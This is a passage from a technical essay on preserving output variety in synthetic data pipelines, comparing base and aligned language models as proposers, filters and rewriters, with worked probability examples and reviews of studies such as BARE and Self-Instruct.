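Karouzos and colleagues themselves put the share of lost variety that was among acceptable answers at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the maths tasks, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. These percentages clearly disagree with their distances on MBPP, but both show that most of the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers and that nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was error.

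The two extreme results, on IFEval and HumanEval, are harder to interpret than they look. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys instructions about its form, so a rambling answer can pass. On HumanEval, the base model's accuracy is 1.6% in one of the paper's tables and 18% in another, and at either accuracy few problems had the two correct answers needed to measure a distance. Every row also has a selection effect, because the base model contributes correct answers mainly on the easier problems, which may allow more or fewer approaches than the hard ones.

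The base model's extra usable variety is also small in absolute terms on maths. By Vendi score, its correct answers to a GSM8K problem amounted to 1.7 different answers, against 1.3 to 1.6 for the aligned models. On IFEval, the base model scored 3.2 and the aligned models 2.1 to 2.3.

Variety still had some practical value when the researchers took a majority vote over 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model from 56% to 80%, while Think, whose answers barely varied, gained 0.4 points. Even with 16 votes, the base model only matched a single answer from Instruct. Two models that both scored about 49% on algebra offer a fairer comparison. RL-Zero-Math, which had twice the variety among its correct answers, gained 15 points from voting, while Think with its written reasoning switched off gained 7.

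Stories have no answer key, so this split can't be made for them. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in the aligned models, but a judge preferred the aligned stories at least 97% of the time. If the judge is roughly right, few of the base model's stories were good enough to use unedited. A few may still have contained a premise worth rewriting, which this test cannot detect.

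### More good answers, and more repeats among them

Shypula and colleagues tested meaning directly and got a less favorable result for base models. They adapted 108 programming-contest problems into prompts that describe a program's inputs but not its purpose. Given a list of coordinates, for example, a model could write a program that computes a distance, an average or anything else. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt.

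A program was valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on all of those inputs. These definitions require no judge model, and renaming variables does not count as variety. However, validity is a low standard of quality, since a pointless program can meet it.

The team used Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), with aligned versions from Meta and from the open Tulu recipes. They reported differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 count as large.

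| Comparison, programs | Embedding distance | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT against base | −0.42 | +1.36 |
| DPO against base | −2.37 | +1.10 |
| Reinforcement learning against base | −2.12 | +1.54 |
| Reinforcement learning against SFT | −2.29 | +2.49 |

The aligned models' programs were more similar to one another when measured with an embedding model, but they gave more usable variety per draw because far more of them ran. Among valid programs, the models trained with reinforcement learning had many more duplicates than the SFT models (d = −3.12), but the increase in valid programs outweighed the increase in duplicates.

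That last comparison is the closest to a pipeline that filters. It shows that preference tuning lowers variety per valid program relative to SFT. A similar loss relative to the base model is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include base models.

It is also unclear how the pairwise score treats a working program paired with a broken one. The main text counts them as different, but an appendix gives the pair zero. Under the first rule, a model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5. The appendix indicates that most of the experiments used the simple ratio E, which doesn't have this problem.

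For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini judge quality and similarity. Here are the raw scores for Llama 3.1 with no examples in the prompt, each out of 100:

| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| 8B Tulu, SFT | 59 | 60 | 20 |
| 8B Tulu, full | 91 | 25 | 19 |
| 70B base | 56 | 60 | 18 |
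| 70B Tulu, SFT | 68 | 57 | 23 |
| 70B Tulu, full | 92 | 21 | 16 |
| 70B Llama-Instruct | 69 | 29 | 11 |

The small base model scored clearly lower, but the large one scored higher than both fully aligned 70B models, and the SFT model scored highest of all. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary statistics, which put preference tuning well ahead of SFT for stories (d = 1.54). Meta's aligned models scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons across sizes and prompts. Their quality scores were surprisingly low for chat models, which may be partly due to the prompt format.

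Adding two examples to the prompt changed the ranking again. The 70B base model fell from 18 to 10, and the full Tulu model rose from 16 to 19. When the two examples included written reasoning, the base model scored 18 and the Tulu model 20. Anyone citing this study against base models should therefore mention the model size and the prompt. The study does suggest that a lightly trained SFT model is worth trying as a proposer, since it keeps most of the base model's variety and produces fewer unusable drafts.

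The study can also help in choosing the size of the proposer. When each model generated 32 programs per prompt, the smaller models produced more distinct valid programs per parameter, and models of around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient. Shypula and colleagues caution that small models might run out of new programs sooner with many more samples.

### Several answers inside one

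Some of the variety lost between answers may reappear within each answer. A base model asked five times whether a disputed claim is true might answer "yes" three times and "no" twice. An aligned model might give five nearly identical answers, each explaining both sides.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this idea on the 7B Llama 2 base and chat models. In the title's terms, a model with distributional pluralism spreads different views over repeated answers, while one with Overton pluralism puts the reasonable views into a single answer. The researchers drew five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice.

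| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| **Controversial questions** | | |
| Overlap in word stems between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 2.21 | 4.78 |
| Average length in words | 37 | 412 |
| **Open-ended questions** | | |
| Overlap in word stems between answers | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.08 | 4.94 |
| Average length in words | 149 | 552 |

On the open-ended questions, GPT-4 then rated how much of the information in each base answer a chat answer covered. Base answers that contained something the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer already had. On the controversial questions, most base answers took one side, while chat answers shifted strongly towards presenting both.

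Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety in aligned models comes from quality control and from combining several answers into one. If that held everywhere, using a base model to propose ideas would add little, because one long aligned answer would already contain the base model's good ideas.

Five samples are too few to support so broad a conclusion. An idea that appears once in a hundred base-model answers will usually be missing from five, and finding rare good ideas is a main reason to draw many drafts. The sampling temperature of 0.5 makes such ideas even rarer. The study also tests no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues compare their own results with the study's and think its conclusion holds for only some tasks.

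Whether it is enough to gather several options into one answer also depends on what the user needs. One answer can list six summer trips or set out four views on a tax, but it cannot be six poems at once, and someone building a training set needs many separate examples. For these tasks, sameness across answers is a loss, however rich each answer is.

A second experiment tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model without additional training. The prompt included example answers and a short summary of the target answer. The closest of five base answers to an open-ended question had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers. This supports the view that a base model can already produce good assistant-style answers, although the summary was a large hint.

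### Hundreds of attempts at one problem

The strongest evidence of useful material in base models that training suppresses comes from maths. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

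$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In a hypothetical case, a trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves a second, while its base model solves them 30% and 2% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 128 attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 50% for the trained model and 96% for the base model.

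Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable maths problems, without SFT. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

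During a single training run, success on the first attempt also rose, from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as uncertain as the base model's did not close the gap between the two models.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 problems (setting aside one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, though the samples are small.

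The result applies to this kind of reinforcement learning, not to alignment in general. A 7B Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model however many attempts each had. The code and image comparisons also started from already aligned models, so they provide no direct evidence about base models.

This difference helps explain why the Olmo 3 results look so different. With 16 attempts, Karouzos and colleagues found the following shares of problems solved at least once:

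| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra | 76% | 81% | 79% |
| MATH geometry | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| IFEval | 74% | 89% | 92% |
| MBPP | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 29% | 20% | 19% |

The base model was clearly ahead only on TruthfulQA. Sixteen attempts may be too few for it to catch up on the other benchmarks. Think and Instruct had also learned from stronger models' answers during SFT, the only kind of training that widened coverage in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

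Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning is bounded by the base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would overturn their result, and suggested that better exploration or many-step tasks might. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can carry a model beyond its base. A pipeline builder needs only the weaker claim that base models sometimes find solutions that a particular aligned model practically never produces.

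A pipeline can use those solutions only if it can identify them. Pass@k gives full credit even if only one attempt in 128 is right, but it doesn't measure whether the pipeline could find that attempt. A unit test can pick out the right attempt for code, but there is usually no equivalent for an essay or a plan.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how many answers each study drew. Suppose an aligned model always suggests a good trip but has only four to offer, all equally likely. A base model suggests a good trip 30% of the time, spread evenly over fifty. If a share $a$ of the drafts is good and there are $m$ equally likely good ideas, the expected number of different good ideas after $n$ draws is

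$$m \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{a}{m}\right)^n\right)$$

| Draws | Aligned: all good, 4 trips | Base: 30% good, 50 trips | Base: 3% good, 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

After ten draws, the aligned model leads, as aligned models did for programs in the study by Shypula and colleagues. By forty, the base model with 30% good drafts is far ahead, much as base models overtook trained ones in the study by Yue and colleagues. The base model with 3% good drafts is still behind after a hundred. The share of good drafts clearly matters, although real models favor some ideas over others, which would slow all three.

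How much of the extra variety is usable depends largely on the task. A small base model that rarely writes working code is in the last column, and a large one asked for story premises may be in the middle one. Tasks also differ in whether they have more than one good idea to find. A school maths problem has one answer and a few sensible routes to it, so past a certain point any extra variety is error.

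Base models are therefore most likely to add usable variety on open-ended tasks where a fair share of drafts is at least repairable, drafts are cheap, and the user wants dozens of separate results. None of these four studies tests that case directly. A direct test would draw hundreds of answers from a base model and from its aligned version, put both sets through the same check, and count the different ideas that pass for the same total cost.

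## Filtering base-model samples with an aligned model

A filter that only checks whether each draft is good enough can keep a base model's usable variety, but one that ranks drafts by how much raters would like them can reproduce the narrow output of an aligned model while using more compute. Both results follow from simple mathematics. The evidence on how real judge models treat unusual drafts is less conclusive, but most of it suggests that they somewhat prefer familiar text.

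### How a filter changes the odds

Suppose the base model writes draft $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $a(y)$. A single draw then produces an accepted copy of $y$ with probability $p(y)\,a(y)$. Summing over all possible drafts gives the overall acceptance rate, $Z = \sum_y p(y)\,a(y)$. The distribution of accepted drafts is therefore

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{Z}$$

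Each accepted draft takes $1/Z$ draws on average, where $Z$ is the acceptance rate. That is about 3 draws at 30% and 100 at 1%.

If the base model never writes a certain answer, its probability $p(y)$ is zero, and so is its probability after filtering, $q(y)$, however good the filter is. A filter can only remove drafts and change the relative odds of those that remain. Two drafts with the same acceptance rate keep the same relative odds as in the base model.

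Suppose a hypothetical request has three good answers, one familiar (A), one less common (B) and one rare (C). A fair filter accepts 90% each of A, B and C, and 5% of junk. A second filter favors familiar answers, accepting 90% of A, 50% of B, 10% of C and 5% of junk.

| Source of answers | A | B | C | Junk | Raw draws per C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no filter | 20% | 8% | 2% | 70% | 50 |
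| Aligned model | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 200 |
| Base model, fair filter | 59% | 24% | 6% | 11% | 56 |
| Base model, filter that favors the familiar | 70% | 16% | 0.8% | 14% | 500 |

With the fair filter, C turns up 3.6 times as often per draw as from the aligned model. Each draft also needs a check, so the pipeline finds C with less compute only if a base draft and its check together use less than 3.6 aligned answers do. With the other filter, the pipeline needs 500 draws to find C, and asking the aligned model directly would be faster. The break-even acceptance rate for C is 25%.

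A spot check of quality would barely distinguish the two filters, since 89% of the accepted answers are good with one and 86% with the other. Noticing the bias requires looking at which good answers the filter rejects.

### When a filter repeats alignment

Recall that perfect RLHF training reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the price of moving away from that model. With the base model $p$ as the reference, the result is

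$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}$$

where $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the definition of KL divergence shows that, on the RLHF objective, any distribution $q$ scores

$$J(q) = \beta\,\big(\log Z_\beta - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)\big)$$

The divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $p_\beta$ is the only optimum.

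A filter can draw from this distribution without any training. Let it accept each draft with probability

$$a(y) = e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, which keeps the probability at or below 1. When this goes into the formula for accepted drafts, $r_{\max}$ cancels and the result is exactly $p_\beta$. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used this method to collect training pairs from an SFT model. They drew 64 candidates per prompt and kept 8. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes a close relative that draws $k$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which approaches the same optimum as $k$ grows.

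In the example, a filter that accepts every A, 11.8% of B, 5.3% of C and no junk produces the same mix as the aligned model, with 95% A, 4.5% B and 0.5% C. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards for B and C need to be only 0.21 and 0.29 below the reward for A to give these acceptance rates. The pipeline then needs 950 base-model draws for each C, almost five times as many as the aligned model.

Conversely, any filter with acceptance rates $a(y)$ above zero corresponds to a reward of $\beta \ln a(y)$. Filtering therefore does not inherently preserve more variety than training. The effect on variety depends on how much the acceptance rates differ among good answers.

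The match is exact only if training starts from the base model and reaches its optimum. In practice, RLHF usually starts from an SFT model that has already lost variety, so filtering base drafts with the same reward model should preserve more variety.

### Filtering with a pass mark

A perfect pass mark accepts every adequate draft and rejects the rest. The good answers then keep the base model's odds of 20 to 8 to 2, which makes the output 67% A, 27% B and 7% C. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that no other distribution containing only correct answers is closer to the base model in KL divergence. To see why, call the filtered distribution $p_*$. Any $q$ that contains only adequate answers satisfies

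$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \log\frac{1}{Z} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_*)$$

The first term is the same for every such $q$, and the second is zero only for $p_*$.

As $\beta$ shrinks, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing should in theory approach the same distribution. In practice it often collapses, and Dymetman explains why with a toy model that has five possible answers, three of them valid. Ideally, the model would give the three valid answers 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. Suppose training can reach only two imperfect versions. One gives valid answers 93% of the time, in almost the right shares. The other gives valid answers 98% of the time, but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the second version scores higher on the training objective because it makes fewer errors. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a $\beta$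 of 0.001 as common, which is far below that threshold.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training without a KL penalty. In its simplified model, the correct solution that starts out most probable ends up with all the probability, even though every correct solution earns the same reward.

A filter avoids this problem because it never changes the model. But it needs $1/Z$ draws for each output, which is a lot when few drafts pass. Kruszewski and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate the filtered distribution, with a setting that trades accuracy per attempt for coverage of all the correct answers. On proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, the versions set to favor coverage solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared.

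Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety among correct answers, which is in effect the variety that would remain after a perfect filter. For school maths, the base model's lead in this variety was small. A larger gain requires a task with more good answers, and programs can rarely recognise good answers to such tasks.

### Best-of-n

To see how best-of-n changes the odds, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers tie, the winner (the top scorer of the $n$ drafts) is $y$ with probability

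$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Suppose a judge always ranks A above B, B above C, and C above junk:

| n | A | B | C | Junk | Raw draws per C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 2% | 70% | 50 |
| 4 | 59% | 14% | 2.9% | 24% | 140 |
| 16 | 97% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 8,500 |

C's share rises slightly at first because C beats junk. By $n = 16$, the output is narrower than the aligned model's, even though the judge correctly identifies which answers are good. As $n$ grows further, A's share approaches 100%. If the judge ranked C first instead, C's share would rise to 28% at $n = 16$, but it would also approach 100% as $n$ grew further.

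Researchers often measure how far best-of-n moves from the original model with the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, p) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the right-hand side is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, so the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the A/B/C example at $n = 16$, the divergence is 1.49 and the formula gives 1.84. As $n$ increases further, the divergence levels off at 1.61, its value when every winner is A.

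The formula is accurate when exact repeats among the $n$ drafts are very unlikely, as with long texts. Even then, a modest divergence does not guarantee variety. At $n = 1{,}000$ the formula gives a divergence of only 5.9, although each winning draft typically comes from around the top thousandth of what the base model would write.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner beats a single ordinary draft at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% at $n = 4$ and 94% at $n = 16$. Large values of $n$ therefore add little measured quality while continuing to reduce variety. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding that best-of-16 kept its variety, because they compared single summaries of many different posts, and the narrowing should appear among repeated winners for one prompt. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the drafts instead of always taking the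 best one, mainly for safety in planning.

### How model judges treat unusual text

The judge's taste is therefore central, and there is reason to worry about it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 stories by people on a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent aligned models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters and a model judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

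| Quality | People's scores: human / AI stories | Judge's scores: human / AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 / 3.18 | 4.68 / 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 / 3.18 | 4.20 / 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 |

People's ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups on any of these four qualities, but the judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all four. For the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had a correlation of 0.01 with people's. The judge also gave lower scores, most clearly for originality and novelty, to stories with higher perplexity, meaning text that is harder for a language model to predict.

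Forum stories are a reasonable stand-in for rough, original writing, but the study used only one judge and did not test base-model text. Its human raters also slightly preferred more predictable stories, so the judge's preference for them is not entirely peculiar to models. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so a pass mark of 4 would have admitted nearly all of them, while choosing the top 100 by score would have removed many more.

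Zhu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in much plainer text. They put one synthetic entry, such as an email or a maths problem, among three real ones and asked a strong model to pick out the entry of lower quality. Random guessing would miss the synthetic entry 75% of the time, but on some datasets the judge missed it much more often, which means it picked real entries more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that the aligned model wrote such typical entries that the less common real ones looked wrong beside them. If so, a filter built this way would reject the unusual drafts that a base model is meant to supply.

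Researchers disagree about why judges favor some texts. One hypothesis is that judges reward text they find easy to predict. However, when judges compared answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 for code and 1.03 for health questions. The figure for code rose to 1.88 when the judge recognized the text as its own.

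*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing the stated author of a text changed its scores. Familiarity cannot explain this, because the text itself was identical. A filter's prompt should therefore not mention that a base model wrote the drafts.

Self-preference probably does less harm when every candidate comes from the base model than when aligned answers compete in the same pool, but the judge could still favor the base drafts that sound most like an assistant. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reviews possible fixes, including judges from a different model family and panels of different judges. A panel averages out its members' individual biases but not the ones they share. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that behave similarly to them, so choosing a judge from a different family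 may not be enough to remove the bias.

### Simple rules on raw GPT-3 output

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early pipeline, used no model as a judge, so the question of a judge's taste did not arise. It used the original GPT-3, a base model, to generate tasks for training a model to follow instructions. The pipeline began with 175 tasks written by people. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks.

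The filter was a set of rules. A new instruction had to score below 0.7 against every existing one on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. Other rules removed tasks that mentioned images or graphs, instructions that were too long or too short, exact duplicates, and answers that repeated the input. After filtering, 52,445 instructions remained, with 82,439 worked examples.

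One of the researchers checked a random example for each of 200 instructions:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

The rules measured length and overlap but could not be used to check whether an answer was true, so almost half of the examples contained an error. They also did not favor familiar ideas, and the overlap rule even favored new wording. The base model was much better at inventing tasks than at solving them.

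The data was useful despite the errors. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on it raised the model's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT, OpenAI's aligned version of GPT-3. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues kept the tasks but had a later InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the resulting model did 10% better in human ratings. Many drafts with wrong answers were therefore worth repairing for use as training data, but a filter can only keep or discard them.

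### Few direct tests

Hardly any published work directly tests having a base model propose ideas and an aligned model filter them, then counts the different good ideas that get through. The closest experiment is in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, by Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025). They generated reasoning problems with the Qwen3-4B base model and with its aligned version, up to 10,000 from each set-up, and tried several filters. One filter had a model answer each problem several times and dropped the problem if the most common answer differed from the one supplied with it.

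Filtering improved the training data, but the researchers judged success by the accuracy of a model trained on the problems, which cannot show whether the filters kept the base model's variety. The agreement filter is also biased, since it drops sound problems that are too hard for the model checking them.

In a separate part of the study that used only aligned models, Yu and colleagues found that applying one reward cutoff to all instructions changed the mix of topics, because some topics get higher scores than others. They switched to generating a batch of 32 instructions from each prompt and keeping the best one. This protects the mix of topics, though selection within each batch is still best-of-32.

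*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) provides more encouraging but limited evidence. Its filter accepted only 3.45% of 54,236 candidates, yet the accepted set covered 184 of 200 clusters of meaning, compared with 187 for a random set of the same size. However, the candidates answered many different prompts, so the clusters mostly reflect topic coverage. The filter also selected for agreement among evaluators as well as quality. In a repeat run with another model, nearly half of the accepted answers were ones labelled undesirable.

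Anyone building a pipeline can run a more relevant test in an afternoon by writing thirty unusual but sound answers in rough prose, mixing them with real drafts, and counting how many of the thirty the filter accepts. A low count would show, before they have paid for thousands of drafts, that the filter is discarding the variety.

### Making a filter keep more variety

The most direct remedy is a pass mark for adequacy, ideally a few yes-or-no questions about specific faults. A score can serve too, as long as the cutoff is low. Suppose a judge's scores average 8 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 3 for junk, and that each varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the base model from the earlier example, the cutoff has these effects:

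| Pass mark | Share of C accepted | Raw draws per C | Junk among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 59 | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 100 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 16% | 315 | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 2% | 2,200 | under 0.1% |

Raising the pass mark from 5 to 6 removes most of the junk with acceptable losses. Raising it further mainly removes C. A high enough pass mark works like a ranking, because only the samples the judge scores highest can reach it. The right mark also depends on how much harm a bad answer can do, since the junk that gets through may include unsafe text.

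Removing duplicates makes the relative odds of good answers matter less, because each idea needs to get through only once. In 100 draws from the A/B/C example, the probability that C appears at least once is 84% with the fair filter, 18% with the filter that favors familiar answers, and 39% with the aligned model. Removing duplicates therefore doesn't make up for a biased filter unless the builder also takes many more draws.

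Removing duplicates can also raise the share of junk. The fair filter accepts about 27 good answers and 3.5 pieces of junk from those 100 draws. The good answers reduce to at most three ideas, but the junk pieces are probably all different and all remain, so more than half of the final list may be junk. The list therefore needs a second, closer check, which is practical because so few entries are left.

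Strict duplicate removal also wastes drafts. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) loosened the ROUGE-L limit from 0.7 to 0.85 to discard fewer paid-for generations, then grouped similar instructions so that each training batch stayed varied. ROUGE-L compares wording, so four differently worded drafts about a camping trip to Yellowstone could all pass either limit. Comparing embeddings or asking a model whether two drafts share an idea catches more of these repeats. The comparison should include the examples in the prompt. On one coding task, Zhu and colleagues found that the base model copied phrases from its examples, which made its drafts look more realistic to the judge even though they were less varied than the aligned model's.

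When the user wants a fixed number of answers, the program can choose a varied set instead of the top scorers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a simple version for training data. The program goes down the list from the highest score and adds an item only if its cosine similarity to everything already chosen is below a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_{s \in S} \cos\big(f(y), f(s)\big) < \tau$$

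Here $S$ is the set chosen so far and $f$ is the embedding model. In the A/B/C example, the program takes one A, skips the other copies, and reaches B and C even if the judge scores them lower. Song describes a related method, DivPO, which selects high-quality but rare answers for preference tuning.

Selecting samples for variety should come after the pass mark. A newsletter advert is unlike every summer trip on the list, so a program that selects only for differences would choose it early.

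## Rewriting base-model drafts with an aligned model

Rewriting makes use of drafts that a filter would discard. In *BARE*, the best-documented pipeline of this kind, it usually produced better training data than an aligned model alone, although in the one task with a proper control, the rewriting contributed more of the gain than the base model did. The rewritten drafts mostly stayed as varied in subject as the originals. Rewriting is more likely to reduce variety in style and viewpoint, because aligned models shift the text they revise towards the same polished register, even when told to change as little as possible.

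### How BARE works

Zhu and colleagues designed *BARE* (Base-Refine) for people who need a large training set but have only a handful of examples. They presented it in the ICML workshop paper *Leveraging Base Language Models for Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*. Other methods start from much more material. OSS-Instruct, for example, uses 80,000 code snippets.

For school maths, the base model's prompt introduces a few word problems, then gives three with worked answers, each between a start marker and an end marker. It ends with another start marker, so the natural continuation is a fourth problem. A program runs this prompt 1,000 times independently.

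An aligned model then receives each draft separately, together with examples of good problems. Its instructions are to bring the draft's style closer to that of the examples, clear up ambiguities and correct errors without changing the theme. It rewrites each draft once, and all the rewrites go into the training set.

One of the real drafts asks how many buses a school must rent to take 45 pupils on a field trip if each bus holds 23. The base model divided 45 by 23, got 1, and wrote that the other 22 pupils would go in the school's van, which the question didn't mention. The refiner, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, added to the question that the school has no van or other vehicle, and changed the answer to two buses.

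A filter that checks answers would have dropped this draft. The rewrite keeps the trip and the numbers and gives the van a purpose. But the original question was fine, so changing only the answer would have been enough.

### What the training results show

To find out whether the data was any good, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on each set of 1,000 problems and tested it on 500 real problems from GSM8K. Before this training it solved 21.8% of them. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, by who wrote the drafts and who rewrote them:

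| Drafts written by | Not rewritten | Rewritten by Llama 70B Instruct | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama 70B base | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The May 2025 revision of the paper adds a comparison with 1,000 human-written problems from GSM8K's training set, which gave 26.6%. Problems generated by GPT-4o and left unrewritten gave 22.4%.

The top row is the control. It keeps the two-step design but replaces the base model with an aligned one, which separates the effect of the base drafts from the effect of a second pass. Base drafts improved results by 4 to 5 points in every column. Rewriting by GPT-4o improved them by about 13 points in both rows, and rewriting by Llama by about 7.5. Zhu and colleagues reasonably call the base model a key reason for the method's success, but rewriting with a good model mattered more.

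The 17.8% figure is slightly uncertain because the paper's table for the control gives 22.4% for the same unrewritten data. The 22.4% may be a copying error, since the figure is 17.8% everywhere else it appears in the paper. If 22.4% is right, base drafts had an advantage only after rewriting.

With 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 4 or 5 points could be luck. The gap appears in all three columns, which makes luck less likely, but the columns share their test problems and probably their drafts.

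The advantage also depends on having very few examples. Zhu and colleagues enlarged the pool of human-written examples from 3 to as many as 3,000, drawing three at random for each prompt. The result of training on the aligned model's problems rose from 17.8% with a pool of three to 28.4% at the next pool size they tested, and by about 100 examples it matched *BARE*. Someone who can write a hundred varied maths problems may therefore not need a base model to produce a thousand more.

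Generating ten times as much data did not help either. With 10,000 items from the 8B models, every method scored lower on the two tasks tested than it had with 1,000 items, perhaps because the researchers trained for two passes over the data instead of four. *BARE* still ranked first on both tasks, by 4.1 points on coding questions and 1.3 points on medical ones.

### Prompting an aligned model for variety

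Zhu and colleagues also tried to get more variety out of GPT-4o by changing its prompt. A lower average similarity means more varied problems:

| Source of the maths problems | Similarity | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B base, not rewritten | 0.313 | 22% |
| Llama 70B Instruct, same prompt each time | 0.421 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, same prompt each time | 0.427 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, writing as different personas | 0.308 | 24% |
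| GPT-4o, shown earlier problems and told to differ | 0.398 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, many problems in one answer | 0.347 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, different examples in each prompt | 0.463 | not tested |
| Llama 8B base, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.295 | 33% |

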